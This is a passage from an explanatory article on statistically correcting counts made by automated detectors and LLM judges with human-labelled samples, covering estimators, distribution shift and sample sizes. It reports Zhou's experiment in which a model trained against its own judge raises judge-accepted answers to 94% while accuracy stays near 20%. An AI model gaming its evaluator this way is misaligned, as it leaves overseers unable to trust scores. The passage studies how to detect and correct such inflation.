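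The headline reductions in labelling effort are larger, at 9 times for the birds and 12 times for the buildings. They assume that confirming a detection takes 26% as long as marking an object from scratch, a figure based on timings from a different set of images. This assumption is reasonable for false positives, but someone who only confirms detections won't find objects the detector missed. The reference count for the birds also came from people screening and correcting the detector's output, so it may omit any roost the detector missed completely.

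The intervals were also too narrow. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true count at most about 80% of the time.

An image with a detector count of zero can never be selected, so Perez and colleagues suggest adding a small amount to every count. Checkers will still rarely see such images, and if one contains 50 buildings but has an adjusted count of 0.1, its ratio is 500 and it dominates the estimate. This makes DISCount a poor choice where a low count benefits the policy. On a salmon farm, inspectors using it would be less likely to check the cages where lice had gone uncounted.

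Newer methods use the labels collected so far to choose which item to label next. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) describes one that counts birds and updates the detector as labels arrive. Ordinary sampling from groups of items with similar automatic scores is simpler and worth trying first. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) found that how much the newer methods appear to help depends on what they are compared with, and recommends comparing them with this grouped sampling as well as with uniform random sampling.

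### Where the labels must come from

The Rogan-Gladen estimate, prediction-powered inference and DISCount all assume that the labelled examples show how the detector errs on the data it is counting. A random sample of those data meets this assumption, apart from sampling error. So does DISCount's sample, because the chance of selecting each image is known. Old labels meet it only if the relevant error rates have stayed the same. The labels must also be right, or the correction will pass on their errors, just as tuning louse cameras to farm counts passed on the errors in those counts.

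#### When conditions change

Much recent work concerns language models that judge other models' answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the Rogan-Gladen estimate because it stays unbiased under distribution shift, while prediction-powered inference can become biased. This holds when the shift changes only the share of correct answers, but not when it changes the judge's error rates.

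Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this claim by comparing Rogan-Gladen with their own method, which learns from labels how to interpret each judge's score. They varied the share of positive cases among the labels while the test data stayed at about 51%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate's average error never exceeded 0.007, while their own method was off by 0.14 when the share among the labels was 30% or 70%. When the shares matched, their method was much more precise, with an interval about a ninth as wide in the main comparison. An evaluator who can label a random sample of the current data should therefore prefer their method, but one who has to reuse old labels may be safer with Rogan-Gladen.

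Reusing a judge's error rates across models can be worse than not correcting at all. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw scores wrongly put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge's recall exceeded its false-positive rate by 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so no single pair of rates suited both models.

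Labelling each model's answers separately and applying PPI++ got the direction right, but put Gemma about 14 points ahead. Three of the four intervals did not contain the true difference. Labelling each model's own answers is clearly better than reusing labels from another model, but it doesn't make a poor judge reliable.

If only the mix of inputs has changed, an evaluator can sometimes give more weight to the labelled examples that resemble the new data. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) develops estimators for this case. Reweighting might help a louse camera if murky images were rare in the labelled sample and are common now, but it can't help with images unlike any in the sample. *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift* (2024) mentions periodic checks by an expert, which would catch both kinds of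 change.

#### When the policy has been optimized

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that old labels fail under optimization. Zhou trained a small language model on school maths problems, rewarding answers that the model itself judged correct without seeing the answer key. The answer key provided the reference count.

| | Before training | After training |
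|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| False-positive rate | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Recall minus false-positive rate | 0.313 | 0.059 |

Before training, the Rogan-Gladen estimate would have worked almost perfectly:

$$\frac{0.716 - 0.651}{0.313} \approx 0.21$$

After training, the same error rates turn the judge's 93.8% into

$$\frac{0.938 - 0.651}{0.313} \approx 0.92$$

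The correction therefore removes hardly any of the inflation. Using new error rates would be correct in principle, but dividing by 0.059 turns a one-percentage-point error in the acceptance rate into a 17-point error in the estimate. By this stage it is better to rely mainly on the hand labels.

When Zhou showed the original judge the trained model's wrong answers, the judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%. The hand-checked sample therefore has to come from the trained model's output, even if the judge hasn't changed.

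The same applies when people select outputs by their score. In a coding experiment, Zhou had a judge choose among up to 16 programs per problem. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the share of programs that passed the tests grew from 0.20 with one program to 0.59 with 16, although the selected programs were hardly any better. A random sample of all the programs would not have revealed this increase, because the errors were concentrated among the programs the judge selected.

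The main result shows how badly a correction can fail rather than the typical size of the failure, because Zhou deliberately kept the maths model's accuracy low by suppressing its reasoning. When a model could reason at length and got about 84% right, the gap after training was only 0.09, since there were fewer wrong answers for the judge to accept.

Landesberg and Narayan propose a routine check for such failures. For each new policy, an evaluator labels 50 to 200 outputs and tests whether the average error of the corrected scores is zero. If it isn't, the evaluator recalibrates or declines to report an absolute score. Across 4,961 prompts, three policies passed and a deliberately unhelpful one failed, with its quality overestimated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The labels came from a stronger AI model, not from people. The unhelpful policy was also an easier test than Zhou's policy, because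 its makers told it to be unhelpful instead of training it to score well with the judge.

Landesberg and Narayan treat such policy influence as separate from distribution shift because it can occur even when the prompts stay the same. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) extend prediction-powered inference to predictions that change the outcomes they predict, but they test the theory only in numerical experiments.

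Another option is to fix the detector instead of correcting the count, as redrawing the images did for robots. Zhou made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's. On the trained model's wrong answers, the false-positive rate was 1.2%, compared with 71.9% when the judge was only told to recompute the answer. This works only if the judge can solve the problem. In the coding experiment, writing down an answer first made the smallest judge slightly worse.

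### How many labels to collect

The interval formula also gives the sample size. To estimate the share of true events to within ±*w*, a checker needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{w}\right)^2$$

labels, where *s* is again the standard deviation of the differences between person and detector. A pilot sample can provide a rough value. In the example with 10,000 true events, an interval of ±10% means ±1,000 events, or a *w* of 0.01. With the original detector, *s* is 0.167 and the answer is about 1,070 labels. After the policy has raised the false-positive rate, *s* is 0.306 and the answer is about 3,600.

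Rare events need far more labels. If only 1% of opportunities were true events, the original detector's *s* would fall slightly to 0.143, but a ±10% margin would require a *w* of 0.001. Reaching it in a very large collection would take about 79,000 labels, which makes detector-guided sampling much more attractive.

The balance of labels also matters for the Rogan-Gladen estimate. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten correct and ten incorrect answers, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty. In the HIV example, that would have meant testing more people without the virus.

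Finding a large, common error takes very few labels. After Zhou's training, the judge accepted 94% of answers, but only 20% were correct. A person who labelled 20 random answers would expect to find about four correct ones. That result would give a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 44% for the share of correct answers, which rules out 94%.

Rare errors take many more labels to find. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the number of labels a checker needs is about three divided by the error's frequency, or 300 for an error in 1% of cases and 3,000 for one in 0.1%. In another of Zhou's experiments, a repaired judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. That makes a false-positive rate above 1% unlikely, but a rate of 0.5% would still produce no errors in 380 checks about 15% of the time.

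Sampling error matters most when errors are rare but large. Suppose a detector counts correctly in 9,990 of 10,000 images but misses 500 events in each of the other ten, so its total is 5,000 too low. A random sample of 200 images has an 82% chance of containing none of those ten, in which case the estimated correction and the width of its confidence interval are both zero. If the sample contains exactly one of them, the estimated correction is 25,000, five times too large. The correction is right on average over many samples, but no single sample of 200 can produce the right value. Even with 3,000 labeled images, the correction would typically be off by almost half.

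Optimizing a policy favors such images, because a few of them change the count a lot. Checkers are more likely to catch them if they label every suspicious image, such as those with extreme scores or those on which two detectors disagree. Suppose they flag 100 images, including eight of the bad ones. Labelling all 100 finds 4,000 of the 5,000 missing events. They can use the other 100 labels on a random sample of the remaining 9,900 images, but it will almost certainly miss the other two bad ones.
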